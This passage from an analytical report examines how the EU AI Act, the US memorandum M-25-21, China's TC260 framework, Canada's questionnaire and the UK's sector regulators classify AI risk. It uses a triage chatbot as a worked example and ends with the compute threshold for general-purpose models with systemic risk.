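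| (b) It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Replacing an official's plan with a substantially different one |
| (c) It detects decision-making patterns or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review | Comparing finished benefit checks with earlier ones | Working out criteria from old decisions and proposing a new outcome |
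| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending whether to grant the claim |

The four exceptions share the idea that the system should not materially influence the decision. In the European Commission's view, a system needs to fit only one of them, but authorities should read all four narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights. The Commission also rejects any separate test of whether the system poses a significant risk. A system that fits an exception can therefore be exempt even if some risk remains, while a harmless system that fits none is still classified as high-risk.

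Article 6(3) can also be read another way. It begins with the general principle that a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, then gives the four conditions. Gasiola and colleagues describe this reading as an assessment of the concrete application, in which the conditions indicate that significant risk is absent. For example, a tool that advises judges on how to interpret the rules in minor parking cases is hard to fit under any of the conditions because it makes specific recommendations, but its provider could argue that little harm can follow. The Commission's reading is easier to enforce and probably closer to the text, since the second part of Article 6(3) ties the general principle to the four conditions.

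No exception applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or likely behaviour. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it may involve no prediction or judgement. A tool that ranks job applicants evaluates them, so it stays in the high-risk class even if a recruiter reads every CV.

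The profiling rule can also apply to systems that seem to have another purpose. In another of the European Commission's examples, a system looks for unusual patterns in a company's hiring decisions, which would normally fit exception (c). But the system also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. This is profiling, so the system is high-risk.

Providers decide whether an exception applies, and nobody outside the company has to approve that decision in advance. An exempt system does not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. The provider must still document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, give that documentation to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. The EU shortened the registration form in July 2026 but kept the duty to register.

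### Emotion recognition in different settings

Emotion recognition shows how much purpose and setting can change the legal treatment of one technology. Article 3(39) defines it as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their faces, voices or heart rates. For example, a call centre with software that detects anger in a voice could use it on either the customer or the employee in the same call.

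| Use | Legal status | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring employees' or pupils' emotions, with no medical or safety reason | Banned | Article 5(1)(f) |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education for medical or safety reasons | Allowed, normally high-risk | Exception in Article 5(1)(f); Article 6(2); Annex III, point 1(c) |
| Inferring the emotions of customers, concert audiences or video game players | Allowed, normally high-risk | Article 6(2); Annex III, point 1(c) |
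| Any use exclusively for military purposes | Outside the Act | Article 2(3) |
| Inferring mood only from the words someone types | Not emotion recognition under the Act | Article 3(39) |
| Detecting that a driver is falling asleep | Not emotion recognition under the Act | Article 3(39); Recital 18 |

The call centre may therefore use the software to send angry customers to a more experienced colleague, if it meets the high-risk rules once they apply, but not to check whether its staff sound cheerful. The ban's wording, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page, covers both selling systems for this specific purpose and using them. A provider that sells the software only for use on customers would not violate the ban, but a call centre that used it on its own staff would.

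According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU bans emotion recognition at work and in education mainly because of the imbalance of power there. An employee who objects to the software may worry about losing their job, while a customer can hang up. The European Commission also has serious doubts about the science of emotion recognition, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person does so inconsistently. But those doubts don't explain why the ban covers employees and not customers, because a system that misreads voices will misread both.

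The medical and safety exception needs a different explanation, because an employee has no more power when the employer has a good reason. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the interference with fundamental rights is still excessive in these cases, but that a legitimate purpose, such as protecting someone from injury, outweighs part of it. On this view, the legal class depends on a use's justification as well as its danger, so two uses that intrude equally on the people affected can belong in different classes.

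The high-risk class for other civilian uses of emotion recognition is very broad. The European Commission's examples include police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" and a smartwatch that tells its owner when they seem sad. The smartwatch is high-risk even if only its owner sees the result. A person facing a police camera has far less power than the officer and cannot walk away, which is close to the reason for banning emotion recognition at work. A law based consistently on this power imbalance would probably treat the camera more strictly than the watch.

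The definition also excludes systems that infer emotions without biometric data. Software that infers frustration from how hard and fast someone types uses biometric data, but software that infers it from the words they type does not. An employer could therefore have a language model read staff emails for signs of unhappiness without violating Article 5(1)(f), although data protection and employment law might still prevent it. As language models get better at inferring emotions from text, this distinction will matter more than it did when legislators were thinking mostly about cameras.

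An army employs its soldiers, but the AI Act does not apply if the army uses emotion recognition on them exclusively for military purposes. Other law, including international humanitarian law, may still restrict that use. The exclusion depends on how the system is used, so if the army lends it to the police or a civilian hospital, even temporarily, the Act applies to the new use (Recital 24).

### How authorities would establish the intended purpose

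Providers write the descriptions that determine a system's class, so they have a reason to word them carefully. The European Commission would consider all of a provider's materials together, including contracts, terms of service and usage policies. If these present a system as useful for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if its capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

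Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service would not exclude them from a system's intended purpose if the provider's other materials promoted them. Suppose a provider's terms prohibit using its assistant for recruitment, but its website has a video of a manager asking the assistant to pick the best of five candidates. The video is better evidence of the assistant's real purpose than the terms are. To exclude recruitment effectively, the provider would have to remove the video and describe the same concrete limits in all its materials.

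An email assistant is outside the high-risk class as long as its intended purpose is email. If the provider starts to advertise it as "an assistant for every task in your company", it could become high-risk without any change to the software. The same reasoning could apply to most general chatbots, whose appeal is that people can use them for nearly everything.

The Commission's approach can reasonably be criticised for blurring two definitions. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, and Article 3(13) treats reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose. The two start to overlap if foreseeable uses count as intended whenever a provider fails to exclude them. The reply is that a use the provider invites in its materials is not misuse. This is persuasive for a provider that advertises its product for every task, but less so for one that says little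 about what the product is for.

Human involvement does not change a system's legal class because it does not change the system's intended purpose. The European Commission notes that human oversight is already required for high-risk systems, so a provider cannot avoid the high-risk requirements by promising it. A human role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory. If a benefits system recommends a decision in each case and an official signs it, the system is still high-risk. This is sensible because a signature can quickly become a formality, but it also means that the class does not depend on how carefully the official reviews each recommendation.

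Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk class by dividing a product into parts. Suppose a recruitment product has one module that extracts qualifications from CVs, another that compares them with the job description and a third that sorts the results. The first module might qualify as a narrow procedural task on its own, but the European Commission would assess all three together because their joint output influences who gets an interview. The same applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. As Freshfields explains, a component stays outside the class only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to that purpose.

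The principle is clear for a product that one company designs, but harder to apply when agents connect without anyone planning it. If a company's general assistant sends CVs to another firm's document-analysis agent without being instructed to, perhaps no provider intended the combination. The draft refers to how someone has configured the components for use, which fits a planned product better than an unplanned combination.

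The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft was more than three months late. The consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and Secure Privacy reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. It does not appear to have done so by early December. The Digital Omnibus, which changed the law, was published in the Official Journal the day after the consultation closed. The draft already includes the later dates for high-risk rules, but it lacks the new definition of a safety component and gives the old cut-off date for systems already on the market.

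### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can change a system's purpose after buying it. Suppose a recruitment agency buys an email assistant, whose provider has consistently limited it to correspondence, and sets it up to rank job applicants. This new purpose makes the system high-risk, so under Article 25(1) the agency becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties.

The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists two other ways to become a provider. One is to put one's own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. The other is to substantially modify such a system, if it remains high-risk. Importers, distributors and other third parties can become providers in the same ways.

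Once the agency has taken over this role, the assistant's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. Under the European Union's July amendments, it must still help the agency by supplying technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. It can be fined if it refuses. But it does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

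The agency has to show that the ranking system is safe and fair, but it did not build the software and may not know how it works. The company that built it can refuse to help. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the opposite worry, that companies with no high-risk products could be drawn into helping their customers comply. The exemption protects those companies but makes compliance harder for the new provider. Most agencies will find it more practical to buy a tool that its provider designed for recruitment.

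The result also depends on marketing that the agency had no part in. If the provider had advertised the assistant for every office task, then under the Commission's draft, the assistant would be a high-risk system from the beginning. The provider would have the heavier duties and the agency would be an ordinary deployer, even though the agency would be using the assistant in exactly the same way.

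The law is less clear when one recruiter pastes a few CVs into a chatbot, because Article 25 does not specify how much use amounts to modifying a system's purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article. This case would be one of the most useful to include because it is probably much more common than a formal decision to rebuild a product.

### Abstract risk and the risk of one deployment

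When legislators put a use on the Annex III list, they judged how dangerous that kind of use generally is. Gasiola and colleagues call this an abstract risk assessment. It differs from assessing the concrete risk of one deployment, which depends on the particular errors, people and safeguards involved.

Annex III lists systems that evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits, so the hypothetical benefits agency's system is high-risk, while the government's letter-drafting assistant is not. This distinction is right, because errors in deciding claims do far more damage than errors in drafting letters. But a good appeals office would prevent most of that damage without changing the system's class. A system at a second agency with no appeals office, poorer claimants and twice the error rate would also be high-risk.

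The Act takes some account of these differences after classification. Gasiola and colleagues note that the requirements for high-risk systems scale with the system's purpose and concrete risks. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. Providers of high-risk systems can therefore take different precautions, but all of them must do the assessment and keep the records, even if their system turns out to be nearly harmless.

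Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's original impact assessment or in the Commission's later guidelines. They interpret the law as a two-step balance, which involves weighing the possible harm to fundamental rights against the system's purpose, then considering whether regulation would reduce the risk enough to justify the burden on companies and authorities. This explains why the Act leaves some risks unregulated, but two assessors could easily weigh the same considerations differently. The researchers suggest putting severity first, so that a low probability does not easily outweigh a grave harm.

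### Whether different people would reach the same class

Early evidence suggested that the Act's fixed list of high-risk uses would be hard to apply, even though a fixed list should be easier to apply consistently than a case-by-case assessment. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, examined 106 business AI systems under a draft of the Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the remaining 40%. The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

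That result is now mostly of historical interest because the final Act has different wording and the four exceptions, and the Commission has since published hundreds of pages of examples. The study also measured how often one group of assessors was unsure, not how often separate assessors disagree. Two law firms might each be confident about a system and still classify it differently. To measure agreement, researchers would have to give the same product files to several firms, lawyers or AI models working independently, and compare their answers.

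Some of the new examples could themselves cause disagreement. Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of natural persons (human beings rather than companies). The European Commission counts sole traders as natural persons even in their commercial activity. But it also gives the example of a system that scores the owner of a small business with no separate legal existence, and concludes that the system does not evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. Two lawyers could therefore advise the same bank differently, depending on whether they relied on the general statement or the example.

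A system's legal class can depend partly on facts about the customer that the provider may not have. A company that sells safety software for water networks may not know which of its customers the state has identified as critical, because that status can be confidential. The European Commission suggests two practical options. Providers can build to the high-risk standard anyway, or customers can require it in their contracts without explaining why.

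### The case for and against a fixed list

The main advantage of a list is predictability. A provider has to know its duties before the first sale, when there are no data on actual harm and it may not know who the customers will be. It can compare a planned product with the list and decide whether to build it. The class is also the same in all member states, so a recruitment tool doesn't become high-risk when its provider starts selling in another country. The scenario method of Novelli and colleagues would describe each deployment more accurately, but it could put the same product in a different class for every customer.

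A list also protects people who could not prove their case individually. A rejected job applicant rarely has the evidence to show that a particular tool was dangerous, and doesn't need it if every tool of that kind has to meet the requirements.

The drawback is that the list covers some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones. The smartwatch that comments on its owner's mood is probably one of the harmless systems, and heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, a German technology news report, predicts that the wearables industry will object. AI companionship may be one of the gaps. The European Commission acknowledges that the Act does not specifically classify language-based social companions as high-risk, although one that infers emotions from a user's voice or face could be. A companion that communicates only in text may hold far more information about a lonely teenager than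 the watch does, but it would normally fall outside this part of the list.

The Commission can close lasting gaps by adding uses to the list, but a product may have millions of users before a new entry takes effect. The exceptions in Article 6(3) exempt some systems that the list covers unnecessarily, but they may not apply to the watch, because inferring someone's mood from personal data probably counts as profiling, which the exceptions exclude.

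Any rule based on descriptions also gives companies a reason to describe their products strategically. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", where providers choose methods or measurements that put their systems in a lower class. A provider could call a ranking a "sorted list", or describe a recommendation as "supplementary information" to make it look preparatory. Case-by-case assessment would not solve this and might make it worse, because a company that calculates its own risk has more it can adjust than one that only states its product's purpose.

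Under Article 80, authorities can re-examine a system's classification, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. The European Commission also encourages buyers to check the EU database for systems whose providers have relied on an exemption. The database is less useful when a provider claims its system has no listed use, because that provider doesn't have to register the system or document an exemption. An authority may then learn about the system only when a customer, a competitor or someone harmed by it complains.

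## How other countries classify the same uses

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider usually classifies a system before first selling it. Other governments leave this to the organisation that uses the system or to each sector's regulator. Who classifies the system affects which facts the classification can take into account. For example, a software company knows how its product works but not whether the hospital that buys it will have a nurse check the output.

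A chatbot that triages patients, meaning that it sorts them by how urgently they need care, is a good test case. Suppose a patient types in their symptoms, and the chatbot chooses between an ambulance, a same-day appointment, a routine appointment and rest at home. Hospitals could use the same model in at least three ways:

- In the automatic version, the chatbot directs patients to the service it has chosen and nobody reviews the choice.
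- In the advisory version, a nurse sees the chatbot's suggestion and decides.
- In the intake version, the chatbot only summarises the symptoms, and the nurse decides without a suggestion.

### The "principal basis" test in US federal agencies

In the United States, the closest match to the EU's high-risk class covers only the federal government's own use of AI. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, set it out in a 2025 memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). The memorandum creates no rights or duties for the public, so it would apply to a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital but not to a private one. The Food and Drug Administration might instead regulate a private hospital's chatbot, since it treats some medical AI as a medical device (Irigoyen, Daza et al., *Overview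 of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*, 2026).

The Biden administration had separate categories for AI that affected people's rights and AI that affected their safety. OMB memo M-25-21 merged them into one category, "high-impact AI", according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to government services, and health and safety.

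The memorandum also lists 15 groups of purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. The list doesn't name triage, but a chatbot probably couldn't sort patients by urgency without assessing their risk.

The presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for an agency's decision or action, so it is weaker than it looks. A hospital that thinks its nurses make the real decisions could conclude that the presumption never applied and that it has nothing to explain. Or it could conclude that the presumption applied but the chatbot does not meet the definition, in which case an official must put the reasons in writing. The second reading is more plausible, since the written procedure would have little purpose if agencies could avoid it so easily.

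It is unclear whether the advisory version is high-impact, because OMB doesn't define "principal basis". The phrase "a principal basis" suggests that a decision can have more than one, so a chatbot's suggestion could qualify even if the nurse also considers other evidence. The nurse's involvement doesn't settle the classification, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

A hospital could resolve some of this doubt by giving its nurses 100 test cases in which the chatbot's suggestion is wrong. If they correct 95, the suggestion probably isn't a principal basis for their decisions, but if they correct only 20, it almost certainly is. Counting how often nurses agree with the chatbot would show much less, since they would also agree with it often if both were usually right.

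The intake version seems the least likely to be high-impact, but this depends on what else the nurse sees. If the chatbot's summary leaves out chest pain and the nurse never speaks to the patient, the summary could determine the outcome just as a recommendation could.

As in EU law, a triage questionnaire that follows only human-written rules is outside the definition of AI, even if it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot and just as many patients depend on it.

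### Determinations, waivers and pilots

Each agency has a Chief AI Officer who tracks its high-impact uses. If another official determines that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, they must notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. The Chief AI Officer can overrule the determination at any time.

A high-impact use must meet seven minimum requirements. Before deployment, the agency must test the AI and complete an impact assessment. A colleague who wasn't involved in development must review the assessment. The other requirements cover monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals and public feedback. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may test it by sending it questions and observing the answers. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they met these requirements, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet them.

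A waiver leaves the use in the high-impact class but removes one or more of the requirements. The Chief AI Officer may grant one only after a written assessment of the particular system and context shows that meeting the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably obstruct critical operations. A veterans' hospital might argue, for example, that switching off the chatbot for retesting during an epidemic would leave patients waiting for hours. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year.

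Agencies must publish a summary of every determination and waiver, with reasons, as far as the law allows. This is stricter than the EU's rule for exempt systems, under which only authorities can demand the full reasoning. The weakness is that each agency makes these decisions about its own systems. Its Chief AI Officer must both promote and control AI, and may find it awkward to slow a project that the agency's leaders want.

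Timing can add to this pressure. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers had trouble deciding when in a purchase to assess the risks, because guidance on AI comes on top of the ordinary procurement rules. If a hospital does its assessment after signing a contract, a bad result will be expensive to act on.

A pilot project is exempt from the minimum requirements if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in and out where possible, and the agency should still follow the requirements where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of patients or weeks.

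Small pilots limit the damage a bad chatbot can do, but they are poor at detecting rare errors. Suppose the chatbot tells one patient in 2,000 to rest at home when they need an ambulance. A pilot with 500 patients would have a 78% chance of finding no such error. Even finding none would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate was below about 0.6%. At that rate, a service with a million patients a year could wrongly tell 6,000 of them to rest at home. The patients who opt in may also be younger or better at describing their symptoms than those who come later.

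The exemption therefore allows the lightest rules when the hospital knows least about how the chatbot will perform. A more cautious hospital could have nurses review every case at first, then only a sample once the chatbot had handled an agreed number of patients without a serious error. The hospital would have to choose that number in advance, or it would be tempted to stop checking as soon as the results looked good.

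A "significant modification" after deployment can make the earlier assessment outdated. OMB defines this as a change that alters the AI's impact so much that previous evaluations, training or documentation become misleading. Either the software or the conditions of use can change. If the hospital extends a chatbot tested on adults to children, it may need a new assessment even though nobody has altered the model. Moving an emergency triage system from a rich district to a poor one would not change its legal class in the EU, but under M-25-21 it could at least prompt the agency to reassess the risks.

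### What the US inventories can reveal

Every year, most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses. In principle, these inventories are one of the best places to check whether different officials classify the same tool consistently. If two hospitals used the same chatbot and only one classified it as high-impact, a researcher could compare their published reasons.

But the inventories have large gaps. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable for agencies to report every use of off-the-shelf commercial products separately. For the common uses it lists, agencies only had to certify that such uses existed, though they still had to report any high-impact use individually. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt from the certification.

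These rules make disagreements between agencies harder to see. If one agency decides that a commercial assistant is high-impact when it summarises patients' messages, the agency gives that use its own entry. Another agency may decide that the same use is low-impact and, if it is one of the listed common uses, include it only in a general certification. A researcher who counted the individual entries would miss the second decision and might overestimate how often agencies classify such tools as high-impact.

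Even in a complete inventory, two hospitals could list the same product under different classes without being inconsistent, because one may use the automatic version and the other the intake version. They disagree only if their tasks, patients and checks are similar. An entry with just the product's name and class doesn't show whether they are.

### China's grades for scenario, intelligence and scale

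China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* grades the risks of AI by several factors at once. It replaced version 2.0 in September 2026. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared the framework under the guidance of the country's internet regulator.

The grading system first appeared in version 2.0. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a report from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the grade depends on three factors: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of application. There are five grades, from "low risk" to "extremely serious risk". Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and the principle that safety measures should match the grade, but its wording allows for other factors.

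In the earlier formula for expected loss, scale corresponds to *N*, the number of tasks. The scenario affects several terms, including how badly an error hurts someone. The level of intelligence reflects what the AI can do more than where people use it. China's grade therefore combines factors that the EU mostly covers in separate rules for systems and general-purpose models.

Including scale can change the triage chatbot's classification. At an error rate of one in 2,000, the chatbot would wrongly send home about one patient a year at a clinic with 2,000 annual patients, and about 5,000 at a national service with ten million. The Chinese approach allows a higher grade for the national service. M-25-21 would probably put both in the same class, because it defines high-impact by the effect of a decision, not the number of decisions.

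Both approaches are defensible. A government that wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should inspect the national service first. But each patient faces the same risk in either place, so a patient at the small clinic could reasonably object to getting weaker protection just because fewer people go there. A regulator could avoid this conflict by inspecting larger services first while giving every patient the same basic protections.

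The framework is guidance, so nobody is legally required to accept a grade. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a Chinese news interview, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compares it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. A company that ignores it may still face difficult questions from its regulator. The framework could also become binding indirectly. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading.

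Sheehan and Singer also report that the framework calls on each sector's regulators to adapt the grading to their own fields. Health regulators, for example, could decide how much weight to give a chatbot's error rate for heart attacks. For testing and evaluation, officials plan to combine companies' self-assessments with checks by outside bodies and spot checks by regulators, and they want the tests to change as the technology does, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a state radio website. TC260 has revised the whole framework every year since 2024, so a company may have to reconsider its grade even if its product hasn't changed.

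Under China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI, services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security evaluation and register their algorithms, as Irigoyen and colleagues explain. A public health chatbot might come under this rule because millions of people use it for advice. But because the test is public influence, it may miss a small hospital's chatbot that gives dangerous advice to a few hundred patients.

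### Canada's questionnaire and the UK's sector regulators

Canada's federal government uses a more mechanical method. Since 2019, the team behind any federal project that automates a decision about people has had to complete an online questionnaire before releasing software. The version that Irigoyen and colleagues describe has 51 questions about risk and 34 about measures to reduce it. The score puts the system in one of four levels. Level I requires only basic documentation. Level IV, which covers decisions such as immigration and parole, requires an outside expert review, a human who can override the system and a new certification every year.

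The questionnaire covers safeguards as well as dangers, including whether a human can take over. A hospital can therefore get a lower level by employing more nurses to check the chatbot's choices, whereas in the EU a promise of human oversight doesn't lower a system's class. The level could be wrong if the nurses are too busy to check anything. Publishing the assessment helps, because outsiders can challenge implausible answers. The Treasury Board, the government body in charge of the process, can also suspend a project that ignores the assessment.

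Someone had to choose the weights behind the score, as in the scenario method of Novelli and colleagues. But every department uses the same weights, so two departments with the same facts should reach the same level.

The United Kingdom proposed a different approach in a 2023 white paper. The paper set out five general principles and asked existing regulators to assess AI risks in their own fields, without a single AI law or a common list of high-risk uses. A central government team would share templates for assessing risk and look out for new problems.

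No single decision therefore settles how the triage chatbot is classified. The medical devices regulator would ask whether the software counts as a medical device, and the data protection regulator would ask how the hospital handles patients' records. Each would work under its own law and have its own reasons to reassess the product. This suits a regulator that understands hospitals better than a general AI authority would. But if the chatbot's main fault is that it discriminates against people who write poor English, each regulator may assume that another is dealing with it.

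### One chatbot under five sets of rules

The table compares the likely results for the triage chatbot. The EU's entry depends on Annex III of the AI Act, which lists systems for triaging emergency patients.

| Rules | Who classifies | Likely result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider | High-risk if the intended purpose includes emergency triage | Whether a chatbot mainly for routine appointments does emergency triage |
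| US memorandum M-25-21 | The federal agency that uses it | Automatic version high-impact; intake version probably not | Whether the advisory version is "a principal basis" for the nurse's decision |
| China's framework | Companies and sector regulators, with outside checks | A higher grade for a national service than for one clinic | The exact grade, and how to weigh the three factors |
| Canada's directive | The federal department, through a questionnaire | A level from I to IV if it automates a federal decision | The level, and whether the intake version automates a decision at all |
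| UK white paper | Existing regulators, each in its own field | No general AI class | Which regulator takes the lead |

The automatic version receives regulatory scrutiny under all of these approaches if the hospital and the use are within their scope. The approaches differ mostly on the versions in which a nurse takes part, because they give different weight to human involvement. In the EU, the classification usually depends on the system's intended purpose, while in a US agency it can depend on how much influence the output has.

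The scope of the rules may matter more to patients than the classifications do. The US and Canadian rules apply only to federal bodies, which provide a small part of health care in either country. An American who moves from a veterans' hospital to a private one may use the same chatbot but lose the memorandum's guarantee of human review.

### Local fit and the cost of conflicting classes

Local classification can use facts that nobody has when the product goes on sale. A hospital can find out how often its nurses correct the chatbot, how many patients have no telephone and how long an ambulance takes to arrive. If the ambulance takes eight minutes in one town and fifty in another, a patient whom the chatbot initially sends home is much more likely to survive in the first town. A serious risk assessment should take this difference into account.

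Companies and public bodies may have to repeat a lot of work because countries classify the same uses differently. A supplier that sells to hospitals in five countries could need five sets of documents. The classes also don't correspond to each other, because "high-impact" in a US agency describes the role of an output in a decision, while a Canadian level is a score and a Chinese grade also reflects the number of users. A Canadian department would learn very little from an American agency's finding that the chatbot was not high-impact, unless it also learned which version the agency used.

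Keeping up with rule changes is another burden. The 2026 overview by Irigoyen and colleagues still presents the Biden administration's memorandum as the American rule, although M-25-21 replaced it in 2025. If specialists can miss a change like this, a small software company probably will too.

Conflicting classifications also let organisations choose the most convenient one. A supplier could show every new customer the most lenient classification any hospital has given its product. Hospitals short of money would have a reason to accept it, particularly if a stricter one meant hiring another nurse.

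Hospitals could avoid much of the duplication by reusing findings about the model, as Piorkowski and colleagues proposed for companies. US agencies already have instructions in M-25-21 to reuse each other's assessments of AI performance and to simplify approval for uses with similar settings and risks. One hospital could publish how often the chatbot misses stroke symptoms, by age and language. The next hospital would then have to check whether its own patients were similar and whether its nurses caught the errors.

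This works only if the published record keeps the test results separate from the final class. A hospital that reads "the chatbot missed 4 of 200 strokes, and nurses caught 3 of the 4" can cautiously apply the first figure to its own patients. It should be much more doubtful about the second, which depends on the other hospital's nurses and comes from only four cases.

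## How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

A hospital can reuse findings about a model only if someone has tested the model thoroughly, and the company that trained it is usually best placed to do so. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to do this testing, whoever their customers are.

The provider of a model in the systemic-risk class must evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models are in this class.

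### The two conditions in Article 51

The EU classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. The second is that the Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts.

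The first condition is hard to apply directly, because a provider would have to compare its model with its rivals' newest ones. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is one calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have decimal places. Ten thousand chips that each did 10^15 operations a second would reach the threshold in about 12 days.

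Engineers often estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate the computation used to train a model, for example from the model's design or from the hardware. The total includes any later training by the same provider. If the provider uses another model to generate artificial training data and keeps the data private, the total includes the computation used to generate the data but not the computation used to train the other model. All versions that a provider develops from one large training run count as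 the same model, so a release with a new name may not legally be a new model.

A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the software firm retrains the model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations on 100 million tokens of past hiring decisions. By the rule of thumb, this takes 6 × 10^19 operations, or 1/200,000 of the original training compute. The firm is still the provider of the recruitment tool, but it does not take on the duties of the model's provider.

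### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the first condition or learning that its model will meet it, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Providers can know this before training ends because they have to plan and reserve computing power well in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page. The Commission expects them to estimate the computing power they will use before a large training run starts.

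When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, it could present evidence that the model is clearly weaker than the most advanced ones. The provider has to make the case, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers it. If the Commission accepts the argument, those duties end then.

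Safeguards generally don't help a provider argue that its model should be left out of the systemic-risk class. A provider that has trained its model to refuse questions about weapons may have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, but in the Commission's view the model still belongs in the class. This is sensible, because the provider may have added the safeguards only to comply with the law. If they removed the model from the class, the provider could then drop them.

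The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold or that its provider failed to report. For models below the threshold, it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* page reproduces.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it describes |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The model |
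| (b) Quality or size of the training data | The training |
| (c) Training compute, or its estimated cost, duration or energy use | The training |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | The model |
| (e) Results of tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use | The model and some of its affordances |
| (f) Impact on the EU market due to reach | Use |
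| (g) Number of registered end-users | Use |

The Act doesn't specify how to weigh these criteria, and a model doesn't have to meet all of them. After a designation, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

A strong model trained with little compute could go unclassified. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute. But the Commission says it doesn't expect notifications from providers whose models fall below 10^25 floating-point operations unless it has designated those models. In practice, such a model may be classified as posing systemic risk only if the Commission or the scientific panel notices it.

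### The threshold and the official list in 2026

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51 or 52, so the threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, but does not appear to have done so by early December.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

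The argument for raising the threshold is that it reflects the technology of 2023. The class is supposed to contain the most advanced models, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations may be far behind one trained with 10^27. If the threshold stays the same, the Commission could receive many rebuttals from companies whose models are ordinary by current standards.

A relative definition of "high-impact" can't settle how dangerous a model is in absolute terms. A model that could help someone plan an attack in 2023 can still do so now that better models exist. Training methods have also improved, so 10^25 operations probably produce more capability than they did in 2023. The marginal risk from one more model with this ability may be small, but that depends on whether the other models have good safeguards.

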